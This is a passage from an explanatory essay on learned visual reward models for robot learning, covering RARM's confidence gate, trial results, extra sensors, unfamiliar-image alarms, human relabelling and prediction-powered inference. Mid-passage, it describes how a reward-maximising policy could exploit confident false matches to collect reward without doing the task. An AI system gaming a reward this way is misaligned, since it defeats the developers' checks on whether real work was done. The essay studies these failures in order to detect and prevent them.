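If the match passes and lies further along than any earlier one, the robot receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the progress estimate doesn't change and the robot receives no reward. Under unfamiliar lighting, most matches might fail, which would slow learning but not reward the wrong behaviour. This is usually preferable because false rewards tend to do more damage than missing ones.

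The researchers compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. The failure earned half as much reward as the success with the gate, and nearly twice as much without it. Four other reward models gave the failure between 82 and 97 percent of the success's reward. The researchers applied *RARM*'s rule of rewarding only new progress to all four, so these models might do better with their own reward formulas. A single pair of videos also can't show how often the gate works.

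The trials on a real two-armed robot are broader. Each method trained for 90 attempts per task, and the table shows how many of 30 test attempts succeeded.

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | *Robometer* | *RARM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

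*RARM* performed best on every task, by a wide margin on the two long ones. An operator also recorded whether each training attempt had succeeded, so the robot did not depend on the camera alone. The light and clutter varied during these trials, but nobody tested changes in light separately from the clutter. In simulation, removing the gate made learning worse on both tasks tested, and so did making it very strict.

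The confidence gate doesn't block false matches that have high confidence. The same network produces both the match and its confidence, so glare that creates a false match may also raise the confidence. Because the progress estimate never falls, the robot then keeps the reward. If a false match early in the attempt raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.9, the robot gets one unit of reward for the jump and nothing for the real progress between those values.

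A policy that maximised total reward would therefore gain much more from a series of small false jumps than from one big one. If some faulty movement happened to match one clip after another in the right order, the robot could collect most of the reward without doing the task.

### Other sensors and unfamiliar images

A sensor that doesn't depend on light can catch some of these confident errors. The gap between the gripper's fingers shows whether it is holding something, and a force sensor shows whether the robot is supporting the object's weight. The arm's joint sensors show how far it has pulled a handle. *RARM* suggests adding touch or depth sensing, because a camera may not show a loose grasp or a small change in contact.

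Suppose the camera-based model accepts 6 percent of failures as successes and a gripper check accepts 10 percent. If their errors are independent, requiring both to indicate success cuts false acceptances to 0.6 percent of failures. It also increases the number of missed successes. If the model recognises 90 percent of successes and the gripper check 95 percent, both together recognise about 86 percent.

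When the robot does the wrong task well, other sensors can miss the same error as the visual reward. A gripper that holds the wrong cup firmly passes the force check, and a robot that opens the wrong drawer pulls the handle as far as it would have pulled the right one. The arm's position could distinguish the drawers, but only if someone has programmed in where each one is. Extra sensors therefore require some of the task-specific engineering that visual rewards were meant to avoid.

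An alarm for unfamiliar images measures how far a new image's embedding lies from those of the training images, and pauses learning or calls a person when the distance is unusually large. The alarm should receive the original camera image, because an image translator is designed to make unfamiliar images look familiar.

Alarms for unfamiliar images are useful only if they are rare. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means 360 false alarms an hour, so it makes more sense to react to a long run of unfamiliar frames than to a single one. The reward can also be correct on an unfamiliar image or wrong on a familiar one, such as an ordinary-looking image of the robot opening the wrong drawer.

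*HaWMPO* (2026) trains a more specific alarm for policies that practise in generated video. It generates clips from recorded actions and compares them with what really happened, using image similarity, depth, motion and picture quality. A second network learns to predict the error from the generated clip, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the attempt. A developer with some matched pairs of real and simulated scenes could train an alarm for translated images in much the same way.

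### Labelling again as the robot learns

The most direct way to check a reward is still to have people watch the robot's attempts. Each week, a developer might have someone review 50 randomly chosen attempts that the model rewarded. If 15 are failures, about 30 percent of the rewarded attempts are reinforcing the wrong behaviour. A second sample from the unrewarded attempts would show how many successes the model misses. The sampling has to continue as long as the robot is learning, because its behaviour keeps changing.

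Random sampling wastes effort on easy cases. In policy evaluation, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose the 100 most informative real trials across camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions. The same approach could find the lamps and camera angles that cause a reward model to make errors. But attempts chosen because they look suspicious will contain more errors than usual, so averaging over them would overstate the error rate.

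### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

Labels on real attempts are expensive and simulated tests are cheap but biased. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small number of real results to correct the bias in a large number of predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot policies. They run $n$ real trials and recreate each one in the simulator, then run $N$ further trials in simulation only. With $Y_i$ for a real result and $f_i$ for a simulated one, one version of the estimate is

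$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The first sum is the simulated average and the second corrects it by the average difference within the pairs.

A reward model's false-positive rate would be estimated the same way. Suppose the model accepts 4 percent of 2,000 simulated failures. It also accepts 6 of 50 real failures (12 percent) and 3 of their simulated copies (6 percent). The estimate is $4+(12-6)=10$ percent, compared with 4 percent from the simulated average alone.

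The correction removes the bias on average however poor the simulator is, but the extra simulations reduce uncertainty only if the pairs tend to agree. When $N$ is large, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results and $\rho$ is their correlation. Real trials alone give $\sigma_Y^2/n$. The simulator therefore helps only if $\rho>\sigma_f/(2\sigma_Y)$, which is 0.5 when both sets of results are equally spread out.

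The experiments fit this rule. Badithela and colleagues tested a policy on toy kitchen items, using 60 real objects with simulated copies and up to 700 more objects in simulation. The correlation was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25 percent. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was more than 20 percent. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

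A saving of a quarter is modest for the work involved. The researchers needed a 3D model of each of about 120 objects and had to match the simulator's cameras, table and background to the real room. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), another paper on policies, builds the simulated copies with Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs. This might also make the copies look more like the real images, which matters more for a reward model than for a test that uses the simulator's coordinates to determine success.

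Generated video could replace the simulator, but its bias may change with the policy. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two video models overestimated success most for weak policies. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models showed tasks being completed even after the grasp had failed. Better training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A correction measured on a strong policy could therefore be too small for a weak one, so each policy needs its own pairs.

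The real trials also have to randomly sample the conditions in which the robot will work. If glare causes most of the false positives but the simulator doesn't render it, the real and simulated results will hardly correlate. In that case, more simulation won't help, and the developer has to collect more real failures under different lamps.
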